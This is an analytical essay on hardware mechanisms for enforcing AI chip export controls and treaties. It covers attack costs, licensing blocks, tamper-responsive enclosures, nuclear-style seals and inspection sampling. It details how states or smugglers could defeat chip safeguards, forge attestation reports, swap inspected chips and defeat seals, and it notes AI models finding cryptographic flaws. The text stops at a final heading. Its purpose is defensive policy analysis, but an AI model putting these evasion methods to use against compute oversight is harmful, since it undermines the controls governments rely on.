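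The figures from Christopher Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon security chip are real but old. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010) reports that his six months of reverse-engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially, and that he could then get into each further chip in six or seven hours. He practised on chips he bought in bulk for pennies, whereas ruining 100 H100s for practice would add $3 million to the fixed cost.

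### What makes an attack cheap to repeat

If every chip of a model held the same secret key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip would have it for all of them, and c would be close to zero. ENISA's evaluators give no exploitation points once a master key shared by every device has leaked. A different key in each chip forces the attacker to repeat the extraction, but not the research. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) points out that chips of one family have the same layout, so an attacker can learn on a practice chip how to extract the key from the others.

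Unique keys give little protection if the chips share a flaw in code that nobody can change, as AMD's Milan processors do. Shen and Qin rewrote the server's firmware through its built-in management computer, so an owner could probably automate at least that step across a data centre. AMD had announced the boot flaw without technical details, so Shen and Qin had to do substantial one-time work to reconstruct it from the firmware. Their published code spares other attackers most of that work.

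The memory attacks of 2025 take more work to repeat because, as *TEE Anchor* notes, someone has to install an interposer on each machine. At WireTap's 45 minutes per machine, 10,000 servers would take 7,500 hours, or about a month for 50 technicians, which is tedious but well within a state's means.

Sometimes the attacker needs only one key. With the key from a single Intel processor, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports on any other processor. An inspector who checks only that a report comes from some genuine chip would accept thousands of forgeries made with that key. Even machines with separate keys may hold the same secret. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain network for confidential programs, and received the seed that the whole test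 network relied on.

A location check can avoid this weakness if the export agency keeps a list of every chip's public key and expects a separate answer from each chip. A smuggler would then need 10,000 private keys to hide 10,000 missing chips. Treaty inspectors could likewise match every report to a listed chip and investigate any key used to sign for more work than one chip could do.

Time limits also raise the cost of repeating an attack. ENISA gives the example of a lost card whose issuer cancels the key within days, which makes a week-long extraction useless. Suppose a smuggler has 500 chips that must answer a location check every week, and each extraction takes six and a half hours, as Tarnovsky's did. One machine running nonstop would need 19 weeks, so the smuggler would need about 20 machines to finish before the next check.

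### Petrie's thousands of off-switches

A chip that needs a licence to run usually has one mechanism that checks the licence, so an attacker who defeats that mechanism can run the chip without one. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a minor but essential part of the chip's work, such as a switch that sends data left or right.

A block has no usage allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature against a hardwired public key, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's results become faulty. An old licence won't work because the random number will have changed.

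The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by raising c. If a chip had 10,000 blocks and a machine could disable one a minute (an invented and probably generous speed), disabling them all would take 167 hours, or about a week. The edits could also damage the chip. If each had a 99.99% chance of leaving it unharmed, only 37% of chips would survive all 10,000. Petrie thinks an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, so the number of edits might be somewhat lower than 10,000.

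The main design also stores only a public key in each block, so the chip holds no secret for an attacker to steal. But thousands of copies of one circuit share the same design mistakes, and a mistake that software could exploit would bring c back down to almost nothing. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block. Some would use different signature algorithms, some would count licences instead of generating random numbers, and some would check parts of a long stored secret without using cryptography.

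The licensing authority's key remains a single point of failure. Petrie's earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), warns that anyone who obtained this key could forge licences, and that a stolen firmware-signing key would make altered firmware look legitimate. For the newer design, Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the licensing key and giving each batch of chips a different licensing key, so that a stolen key exposes only one batch.

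Ansari doubts that each block can fit into 40,000 transistors once designers add defences against power analysis and deliberate faults. This seems manageable, because a block that holds no secret needs little protection against power analysis, and even if the blocks grew tenfold, 10,000 of them would take up about 5% of an H100's transistors. The bigger problem, which Ansari also notes, is that nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attack.

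### Do invasive attacks scale for a state?

Ansari argues that invasive attacks "do not scale" even for states. This assumes that the attacker must work on each chip separately, that each attack is expensive, and that the attacker needs thousands of chips.

An attacker who wants to make chips miscount their operations by rewiring them must rewire each one. But invasive work on a few chips can produce something reusable, such as a shared key, a copy of the boot code that reveals a flaw, or one key that an inspector will accept for many machines. The high cost of that work then becomes part of the fixed cost F, which a state can spread over its whole stock of chips.

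Whether the cost per chip is prohibitive depends heavily on how long each chip takes to attack, which is unknown. At the table's assumed week per chip, 100,000 chips would take about 1,900 tool-years. At Tarnovsky's six and a half hours per chip, they would take about 74 tool-years. An H100 is far more complex than his security chip, so the lower figure is surely too optimistic for the attacker.

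A state would probably run short of machines and operators before it ran short of money. ENISA says that only a small number of experienced people can use the most specialised tools, and that chip manufacturers generally control most of the second-hand market. A government that suddenly tried to buy 1,900 ion-beam machines would attract attention. It could more easily acquire 100 over several years. At a week per chip, those machines could attack about 5,000 chips in a year at a cost of $250 million. Baker and colleagues design their treaty checks to catch projects that use thousands of chips, so a state might be able to carry out a violation of that size.

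O'Gara and colleagues see a reason for more confidence in how quickly AI chips age, which limits how long an attack stays useful. They assume that chips have a working life of about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two. This matters most for slow attacks, because a state that took two years to alter its chips might have only a year left to use them. However, a country that can't buy newer chips may keep its old ones running for longer.

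So the argument holds for circuit edits on a stock of 100,000 chips, at least if each edit takes days. It is much weaker for a few thousand chips, and it fails if one successful attack can be reused. Ansari worries more about a backdoor added during manufacture, which would not require the state to open any chips.

### Could smugglers buy a finished attack?

Smugglers can split the fixed cost of an attack, though each still pays the full cost per chip. In the example with F at $5 million and c at $2,000, the single smuggler with 500 chips pays $12,000 per chip, which is more than the $10,400 markup in one of the known resale deals. If ten such smugglers split the cost of the research, each would pay $3,000 per chip. A large dealer wouldn't need partners, since at a $10,400 markup the attack breaks even at about 600 chips, and the dealer in that resale deal sold 4,800.

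ENISA scores attacks on the assumption that whoever develops one passes everything on to the next attacker, though according to a footnote, rival criminal organisations may not do this. A specialist could instead keep the method secret and charge smugglers for each key. This would be risky because customers could be informants, and the more widely the specialist sold the service, the sooner the manufacturer would hear of it and cancel the affected certificates.

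Pooling resources would not make an attack that cost $50,000 a chip profitable for smugglers, because each would still pay more per chip than the markup. Designers who want to stop smugglers should therefore worry most about attacks that are hard to invent but easy to repeat.

### Does AI lower the fixed cost for everyone?

Much of the fixed cost is expert time, and AI can now replace some of it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that its Mythos Preview model found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. The model took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing, and the researcher working with it was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴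 steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, but larger versions remain impractical to break.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the result did not endanger any chips. A comparable flaw in a scheme that chips did use could let an attacker forge licences or reports without touching any hardware. This is a good argument for Petrie's mixture of algorithms. The attack on HAWK was not an isolated success. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes in a new benchmark, and between six and 12 of the full-strength ones.

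Checking an attack can take longer than finding it. Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to confirm that another of the model's attacks, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, was correct. Checking would slow an attacker less, because someone who has the chip can try the attack on it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from turning known flaws into working attacks. It estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the previous trend at the second task, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The model's improvement at finding flaws is less certain, because companies reported many more flaws after gaining access but had also begun spending much more on the search. Shen and Qin needed both skills for their work on AMD. They turned a boot flaw that AMD had already announced into a working attack, and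 they discovered that the fuses lacked proper write protection. Most of the tests behind Epoch AI's review involve ordinary software, such as browsers and web applications, rather than a chip's proprietary firmware.

There is much less evidence on physical attacks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) says AI agents reduce the expertise and cost needed to extract secrets from a device's emissions. Its main example is a 2023 system that writes measurement scripts and improves them using the results. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), published a month before the survey, says researchers had not yet studied this use of AI systematically.

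AI might also shorten the planning of an invasive attack. Tarnovsky photographed his chip layer by layer, then used Photoshop to combine the images and plan a route to the core. A model could plausibly speed up that work. But neither the HAWK result nor Epoch AI's review involved opening a package, steering an ion beam or keeping a damaged chip working, so neither is evidence that the hours at the machine, and therefore the cost per chip, will fall.

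A lower fixed cost would help smugglers far more than states. If AI cut F from $5 million to $500,000 in the earlier example, the cost per chip would fall from $12,000 to $3,000 for 500 chips, but only from $2,050 to $2,005 for 100,000. Smugglers will probably be able to get the necessary AI models. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a joint warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful AI hacking tools from malicious users.

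Chip designers can use the same models as attackers to look for flaws, and can start before attackers can. They have to look before manufacture because a mistake in read-only code stays in every chip they sell, while attackers' models keep improving.

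## Protection that must hold without inspectors

Nobody will inspect a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, or any chip in a country that has expelled inspectors. The chip has to detect an attack with its own sensors and power, then ruin whatever the attacker wants before he can get it. For decades, manufacturers have sold enclosures that do this, mostly to guard cryptographic keys. AI chips are harder to guard because they run hot, break down, and may themselves be what the attacker wants.

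### Detecting an intrusion

The first enclosures of this kind wrapped the device in a mesh of fine conducting tracks. A small circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if a drill cuts a track. The circuit has to run even when the device is unplugged, so it needs a battery. Obermaier and Immler (2018) write in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the battery adds weight, makes the device less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. The circuit also can't measure very sensitively because it must run on so little power.

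They prefer enclosures whose own electrical properties supply the key. Immler and co-authors published one in 2018, a foil envelope that wraps around a circuit board. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, explain how it works:

1. The envelope has two layers of 16 copper tracks with a plastic film between them. The tracks form a tiny capacitor wherever they cross, and small manufacturing variations give every envelope a different set of values.
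2. When the power comes on, a circuit inside measures 128 differences between these capacitors and computes a key from them. That key decrypts the device's other secrets.
3. When the power goes off the key disappears, so no battery has to guard it. If someone then drills a hole 0.3 millimetres wide, the drill destroys two tracks. At the next start the circuit computes a different key, and the secrets stay encrypted.

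Heat also changes the capacitors. Garb and colleagues found that warming an enclosure from 20°C to 60°C moved some readings by as much as 1,500 units, while the standard deviation between enclosures is only 2,241 units. The circuit therefore has to correct errors, or warm weather would lock the owner out. But a method that corrects for changes caused by heat may also correct for those caused by a small hole. In simulations, their method still left someone who had drilled through the envelope with 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys, far too many to try.

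The envelope best protects a device that is switched off. Petrie and Aarne point out that computing the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond within milliseconds, so a fast attack on a running device might succeed before the next check. An attacker could also use a needle or a laser to read the key from the wires and registers it passes through, unless reaching them required destroying the envelope.

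Radio can monitor a much larger space. One antenna inside a metal case transmits, another receives, and any object that enters the case changes the pattern of reflections. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, tested this for ten days in a running server, using a robot to lower a 1-millimetre-thick needle through holes in the lid. They set the alarm threshold just high enough that no normal reading would trigger it. A laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and cheap radio chips at 90 to 108.

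All 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. Detection was weaker near the walls of the case, and Staat and colleagues think an attacker could probably reach the underside of the main circuit board, which is close to the bottom of the case.

They also assumed that an attacker couldn't predict how tampering would change the signal. A state with an identical server could learn this by testing it. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, consider an attacker who has studied a replica and transmits a signal to cancel out the change. They put a panel of 64 adjustable reflectors inside the case and vary its settings at random, so the attacker doesn't know which signal to send. The panel also helps the system work in a narrower band, which matters because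 the original uses a band 7 gigahertz wide and may break radio regulations. In a 20-megahertz band, the system missed 77% of needle insertions with the panel in one fixed setting, and between 36% and 70% with random settings.

### Backup power and the response

An owner could unplug a battery-backed device and wait for the battery to run down. Staat and colleagues therefore treat any loss of power as tampering, since nobody can know what happened while the monitor was off. If the device responds by erasing its keys, someone has to load new ones after the battery runs down. If it destroys the chip instead, a long delay in a warehouse could ruin a shipment.

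Erasing the keys defeats a thief who wants them, but the buyer of a smuggled AI chip wants its arithmetic circuits, which will keep working unless they depend on the keys. Petrie and Aarne consider encrypting the chip's firmware, or calibration data it can't run without, so that opening the enclosure would make the encrypted data unreadable. But an attacker who obtained the firmware once could use it to get all their chips working again, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply it.

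They therefore suggest ways of destroying the chip physically:

- *Capacitors* charge up during normal operation and, when the sensors detect tampering, send a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs.
- *Antifuses* are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through the chip and make it work only while they are in the right pattern. This has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
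- *Nanothermite*, a more experimental option, is a material that burns very hot when a small electrical pulse ignites it on the chip's surface.

Each needs energy during the attack. A capacitor gradually loses its charge after the owner unplugs the chip, so it would need a battery too, or would have to fire before its charge ran too low.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, the American standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, has four levels. According to AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a summary of the standard, Level 1 requires only ordinary production-grade parts, and Level 2 adds tamper evidence and a casing that hides the interior. Levels 3 and 4 require the device to respond to an attack.

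| Requirement | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the device must detect tampering | At removable covers and doors | Over the entire enclosure |
| Response to tampering | Immediately erase all unprotected secrets | The same |
| Conditions outside the normal operating range | Built-in protection or rigorous testing | Built-in protection |
| Deliberately induced faults | No requirement in AMD's summary | Built-in protection |

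Amazon's key-management module has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch. Staat and colleagues describe it as certified at Level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2 standard. Someone who drilled through the side of such a case might never trigger the switch, whereas a Level 4 device has to detect the drill wherever it enters.

Neither level requires the device to destroy itself. A module could satisfy the standard by erasing its keys and still keep computing, so a Level 4 certificate isn't evidence that an enclosure could stop an AI chip from working.

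### The commercial modules and their record

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 certificate in April 2025, all made by IBM or Private Machines. IBM's are cryptographic cards that plug into a server. Staat and colleagues report that one of them, the IBM 4767, uses a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors. Private Machines makes a larger enclosure, the ENFORCER R1, which NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes as erasing its keys immediately after physical tampering.

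These certificates were issued under FIPS 140-2, which FIPS 140-3 replaces, and they are expiring. The US standards agency NIST has already moved the IBM 4769's certificate to its historical list. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the newer IBM 4770, had an end date of 21 September 2026. An expired certificate doesn't mean anyone has found a weakness.

Replacements are in progress. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes the company's CSe-Series as still going through Level 4 validation, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that Private Machines' next model was awaiting review in September 2025. Few products attempt this level. Two IBM modules are the only Level 4 devices among the recent certificates that the test laboratory atsec lists.

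According to Petrie and Aarne, nobody has publicly broken the current IBM and Private Machines devices, though researchers did extract a key from an older IBM card, the 4758. That attack exploited the card's software commands without tampering with the enclosure. Staat and colleagues cite an analysis in which the security researcher Ross Anderson found the 4758's physical security to be good.

This is a respectable record against public attacks, but we can infer little from it about attacks by states. Utimaco notes that designers traditionally assumed such modules would stay in secure data centres, so few hostile owners have had years alone with one. A state that had broken a module would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Manufacturers also publish very little about how their protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge them.

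### Heat, openings and repairs

A security module can sit inside a sealed wrapper because it produces little heat. Nvidia's B200 chip produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to pass through whatever encloses the chip.

Petrie and Aarne describe two places for that boundary. One is between the chip and its cooling plate, where the boundary would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Suppose the chip has 16 square centimetres of silicon and the barrier contains 0.1 millimetres of ordinary plastic film, which conducts about 0.2 watts per metre for each degree of difference. For the film to carry 1,200 watts, the chip's side would have to be 375 degrees hotter than the other side. A mesh like that of the 2018 envelope relies on plastic insulation, so it could not go there.

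The boundary could instead surround both the chip and the cooling plate, but then air or coolant has to pass through it. For air cooling, one proposal is a metal foam that lets air through without giving a straight path to the chip, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. Power and network cables also need openings, and Level 4 would require the sensors to cover every opening.

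Cooling also disturbs the sensors. When Staat and colleagues switched on their server's fans, the radio pattern changed sharply. The processors' temperature varied by more than 20 degrees during the tests, and the researchers warn that shipping could expose a device to wider temperature swings, as well as to vibration and shocks.

Repairs are a further obstacle. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, during which the work stopped 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. An enclosure around a single chip would leave most other parts accessible, but one around a whole circuit board could turn a failed power component into the loss of a $30,000 chip. (Larger housings contain more parts that can fail.)

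A technician can't open a conventional mesh and seal it again. A radio-monitored case can be closed and used again after a repair, but only if someone trustworthy records a new reference pattern. Without inspectors, only the owner is there to do it, and the owner could record the pattern after tampering.

Manufacturing would also be difficult. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* gives the need for specialised equipment and batteries as reasons more companies don't use these enclosures. IBM's production process has many intricate steps and intensive quality control, and AI chips would need millions of enclosures.

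### False alarms

If 100,000 enclosures each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, about 100 devices a year will disable themselves for no reason:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100.

With one H100 in each enclosure, that would destroy about $3 million of chips a year out of a stock worth $3 billion. A data centre's operator could afford this loss, but at a rate of 5% it would lose 5,000 chips, worth $150 million.

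Getting the rate down to 0.1% would be hard, and proving it would be harder. That rate allows one false alarm per 1,000 years of an enclosure's operation. The radio system's laboratory instrument takes a quarter of a second per measurement, so it could make about 126 million measurements a year. If errors were independent, no more than one measurement in 126 billion could be wrong. The ten-day server test had no false alarms, but this is weak evidence because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold to produce that result. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 enclosures running for a year without a false alarm.

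Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the sensors will then miss more attacks. Many false alarms could also occur at once, since a failed coolant pump might overheat thousands of enclosures in the same afternoon. Designers can't foresee such a spike from the yearly average.

Someone could cause such an event deliberately. If the tamper response destroys the chips, a saboteur could trigger it by jamming the radio system that Staat and colleagues describe. They say jamming gains an attacker nothing because it triggers the response, but that applies to a thief who wants the keys, not to a saboteur.

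In a treaty, false alarms would also give a state one more way to explain chips that it had ruined while practising.

### Promises about the past and the future

Petrie and Aarne ask only for tamper evidence in verification, since the aim is to prove what chips have already done. They ask for a tamper response in enforcement because it is meant to guarantee what chips will do.

Suppose a state declares that its chips trained no forbidden model last year. It could have falsified the records behind this claim by tampering with the chips, but inspectors check the claim only afterwards, and any penalty comes after that. Tamper evidence is therefore enough, provided the signs of tampering last until the inspection. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so companies could build it sooner than one that needs them.

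If the state promises that its chips won't train a forbidden model next year, then openly breaks that promise by bypassing the hardware that enforces it, marks on the enclosure would only confirm a violation that is already known.

The argument is convincing, but it depends on continued inspections as well as on the difference between claims about the past and promises about the future. Tamper evidence can support a promise about next year if inspectors will still have access then and the state still fears the penalty, but it can't support a claim about last year if nobody will ever see the chips. Petrie and Aarne allow for this by recommending tamper evidence for settings where inspectors can reach the chips and misuse doesn't have to be stopped immediately.

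### Where smuggled chips belong

A chip that must answer location checks needs standalone protection, because no inspector will see it after it reaches the buyer. This is true even though a location check resembles verification in concerning where the chip is now. If someone tampers with the chip, it only needs to erase its key, not destroy itself, because a smuggler who triggers the erasure can no longer answer the check, and the missing reply exposes his front company. Petrie and Aarne propose a similar arrangement for data theft, in which every device regularly sends an "all OK" signal and someone investigates any that stop.

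False alarms would also do less harm, because the 100 affected chips would keep computing and would need only new keys. The manufacturer should examine each chip before issuing its new key, since a smuggler whose attack had failed would also claim that the alarm was false.

Chips that need a licence to run belong with promises about the future, and so does deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls, an idea O'Gara and colleagues raise. The buyer will attack the chip openly, and it has to become useless before the attack succeeds.

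Even an imperfect self-destruct mechanism would hurt smugglers, because they pay for every chip they ruin. If an attack succeeds with probability s, the smuggler ruins an average of (1 − s)/s chips for each one he gets working. At a 50% success rate, he ruins one $30,000 chip for every working chip. In one known resale deal, the markup was about $10,400 a chip. To keep his losses within that markup, he would need to succeed about 74% of the time, even if the labour cost nothing. Licensing would probably raise the markup, so he could afford more failures.

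### Would any existing product stop a state?

The threat that tampering will destroy a chip does little to deter a state that has openly left a treaty if its chips can't run without a licence that the other side now refuses to issue. The state already owns the chips, and they are worthless to it while locked, so even an attack that ruins most of them is worth making. The enclosure would have to defeat nearly every attempt, or make each one so slow that the chips became obsolete first.

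No product on the public market is likely to do this. The Level 4 modules protect small devices that run far cooler than an AI chip, and the standard requires them only to erase secrets. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they say the cost per device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level tampering as an open challenge.

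As with circuit edits, the cost of defeating each additional device matters more than whether a state could open one. Nobody has published that cost for an enclosure around an AI chip. Measuring it would require paying a capable team to attack a large batch, with enough spare chips to learn from failed attempts.

Governments may have better tamper protection than is publicly known. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of secret American projects on hardware security and suggest that officials with access to classified work could better judge whether an enclosure can resist an open attack by a state. A secret American design might suit chips sold under export controls, but it would be much harder to use in a treaty, because China would have to accept a sealed device that could destroy its chips and that its engineers had never been allowed to study.

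## Tamper evidence backed by on-site inspection

If a treaty gives inspectors access to the chips, the chips don't need an enclosure that can destroy them. A state laboratory may be able to open any chip, but a state that wants to stay in the treaty must also reseal each altered chip so well that an inspector can't tell it was opened. The protection only has to make undetected tampering unlikely enough to deter a state that fears exposure.

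Seals are the oldest form of tamper evidence. *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) compares them with locks and burglar alarms. A lock delays an intruder, and an alarm alerts the guards. A seal is often easy to break but should be hard to repair, so evidence of the entry remains until someone inspects it. Roger Johnston had by then spent 14 years leading a team that tests seals at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory.

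### How an inspection might work

AI chips have no inspection regime yet. A procedure that combined existing proposals with nuclear practice might look like this:

1. The state registers every chip, giving its serial number, public key and place in the data centre. Inspectors x-ray a few new chips of each model for later comparison.
2. Inspectors seal the chips, or the servers that hold them, and photograph each seal's unique marks.
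3. Cameras watch the doors and aisles. They are tamper-evident and sign their footage, so that inspectors can tell if someone has opened a camera or replaced a recording.
4. When inspectors arrive, all work on the servers stops and the two sides draw a random sample. Each side picks a secret number and hands over its hash, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum decides which chips to examine. The state can't predict the sample, and the inspectors can't use it as a pretext for visiting the most secret servers.
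5. Inspectors check the seal and key of each chosen chip, x-ray it and compare the image with those of the new chips.
6. They take a few of the chips apart in a laboratory and examine the circuits. (Searching for circuits that someone hid in the original design is a harder job.)

Cankaya also wants continuous monitoring of the site's perimeter, the monitoring equipment's cables, and suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. Seals are only one layer of the plan because Cankaya considers the problem of fully protecting hardware against a highly capable state "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)".

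AI hardware fails often, so technicians would have to break many seals to make repairs. Each repair inside a sealed server would need a witness or a camera recording, and then a new seal. Without that rule, a state could describe any tampering as a repair.

### How many chips to examine

Let f be the share of chips that the state has altered and d the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises the tampering. One randomly chosen chip then exposes the state with probability f × d. If inspectors examine k chips, the chance that at least one exposes it is

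P = 1 − (1 − f × d)^k.

| Share altered (f) | Chance of recognising it (d) | Chips examined (k) | Chance of detection (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 600 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3,000 | 95% |

If the same share of chips has been tampered with, 300 examinations work about as well on a stock of a million as on one of 100,000. But a cheating state needs a certain number of chips, and the larger the stock, the smaller the share they make up. If it needs 5,000, they make up 5% of a stock of 100,000, and 60 examinations that never miss tampering have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a stock of 2 million they make up only 0.25%, and inspectors need about 1,200 examinations for the same chance.

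The method is weak against a state that needs to alter only a few chips. A covert influence campaign might run on 100 chips, or about a dozen servers. If the state had 100,000 chips, that would be 0.1% of them, and inspectors who examined 300 chips would probably miss all the altered ones, even if every examination were perfect. Four such inspections a year would raise the chance of detection to 70%, provided the chips stayed altered.

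If the state learns the whole sample in advance, it can make sure that those chips are clean, and the chance of detection, P, falls to zero. If it learns half of the sample, only 150 of the 300 examinations can catch tampering, and with f at 1% and d at 1, P drops from 95% to 78%.

If 1% of the chips are altered, a sample of 300 contains three of them on average, so the state would need only three clean spares and a few unobserved minutes to swap them after the draw. If it could replace nine in ten of the altered chips before an inspector reached them, the chance of finding at least one would fall from 95% to 26%. Work therefore has to stop before the draw, with cameras on the aisles. Having each chosen chip sign a message helps, since a spare has a different key, but a state that had copied the altered chip's key could have another device answer, so inspectors also need to match the physical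 seal and its marks.

The formula also treats each examination as an independent chance to detect tampering. That is reasonable if inspectors miss half of the altered chips through haste or poor images. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the state has a way to alter chips that the inspectors' instruments can't detect. Then 300 examinations have only a 48% chance of detecting tampering, and more examinations can't raise that above 50%.

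Inspectors can dismantle randomly chosen chips to find tampering that a laboratory can detect but x-rays can't. If a state has altered 1% of its chips, dismantling 20 has an 18% chance of exposing it, and dismantling 300 has a 95% chance. Dismantling 300 H100s costs $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of 100,000. That seems affordable for a treaty between major powers, at least once a year.

### Seals and cameras in nuclear inspections

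The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Weichselbraun's *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* follows the agency's most common seal, a metal button about two centimetres across, through its working life. Inspectors use about 22,000 of these seals a year.

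Technicians drip solder into the cap of each seal and scratch it by hand as it hardens, which leaves a pattern that should be unique. They photograph the pattern and store the photograph in a database. At a nuclear plant, an inspector threads a wire through the seal and around, for example, the handle of a vault, then knots the wire and snaps the cap shut over the knot. The seal can stay there for up to three years. An inspector then takes it back to Vienna, where technicians cut it open and compare the scratches with the photograph. Each seal costs up to $40, of which $3 pays for materials and the rest for this handling.

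Sometimes the technicians can't verify a seal, perhaps because the inspector tied a slip knot. If the seal guarded a large amount of nuclear material, the inspector can look at camera footage and ask the plant's operators what happened. The agency must then arrange an urgent visit to recount the material.

Recounting works less well for chips. If all the uranium is still in the vault, none of it has gone into a bomb, but a chip still in its rack may have been used in a forbidden training run for the past three months. Inspectors would need other records, such as the data that Cankaya wants states to store for inspectors to sample and test later.

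Inspectors of AI chips would also have to visit more often. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency puts most effort into the routes by which a state could get weapons material fastest. Its "near term" category covers routes that would take two years or less. A forbidden training run might take six months, so yearly visits could miss it entirely.

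Waiting for a laboratory in Vienna to check a seal is a drawback for both uses. The IAEA has developed a new seal of aluminium and polycarbonate, with unique patterns etched into its parts, that inspectors can check on the spot. A new design was probably overdue, since *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) reports that the agency had used versions of the metal seal for more than 50 years, which gave attackers a long time to study it.

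### Seals that took 43 seconds to defeat

*Defeating* a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it without detection. Johnston's team closely studied 244 kinds of seal, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards, and found ways to defeat all of them. The attacks took 1.4 minutes on average, with a median of 43 seconds. The first attack on a given kind of seal cost an average of $78 in tools and supplies, and each later one cost 62 cents. Devising a successful attack took 2.3 hours on average, although learning to do it well often took much longer.

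Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, with each extra dollar adding only 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat them. Electronic seals had more parts to attack, and inspectors often trusted the reader's result even when the seal was visibly damaged.

Defeating the seals on 1,000 chips, at 1.4 minutes each, would add about 23 hours to the work of altering the chips. A state would barely notice that delay, so a seal is useful only if inspectors can tell that someone has defeated it. Johnston and Garcia report in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that about 15% of the 289 attacks their team had demonstrated by then left no sign that any technology known to the team could detect. A state would choose one of those attacks, which would make d close to zero for the seal on its own.

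In another test, an undergraduate tampered with some packages of food and medicine, and Johnston's team asked 72 tamper-detection experts at a conference to pick them out. The experts did no better than chance.

Johnston (2014) later wrote in *Physics Today* that he had seen no evidence that current seals were useful beyond "security theater". He said they couldn't withstand resourceful hobbyists, let alone a nuclear state. Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, whose article he was criticising, replied that seals can't stand alone in a verification system and that giving each seal several identifying features makes it more robust. IAEA technicians told Weichselbraun that the metal seal was robust because nobody had yet defeated it. Johnston's answer to that argument is that a seal is, by definition, defeated only if the tampering goes undetected.

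He is right that a clean record proves little, but his results don't show that inspections using seals are useless. An attacker who needs 43 seconds alone with a seal may not get that long in an aisle full of cameras. Johnston and Garcia acknowledge that seals usually work alongside fences, guards and alarms, and that the combination is extremely hard to analyse. They add that sponsors rarely pay for blind tests of whether inspectors would notice an attack.

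Johnston also says that about 60% of his team's attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures and another 30% have more complicated ones. Many require only a change of procedure, such as giving inspectors an unused seal for comparison. Manufacturers can also let testers attack a seal before its design is final. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) reports that this process produced an improved adhesive seal for the IAEA but added cost and delay.

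Johnston prefers an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a secret when the inspector installs the seal and deletes it as soon as the seal detects an intrusion. An ordinary seal instead has to preserve a sign of tampering, which the attacker can hide or erase. An attacker who has to guess a four-byte secret has a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Inspectors must report the secret to headquarters, which also proves that they checked the seal. A state laboratory might still read the secret before the seal could delete it, so the seal would need some of the protection that guards keys in a security module.

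### If the state refuses access

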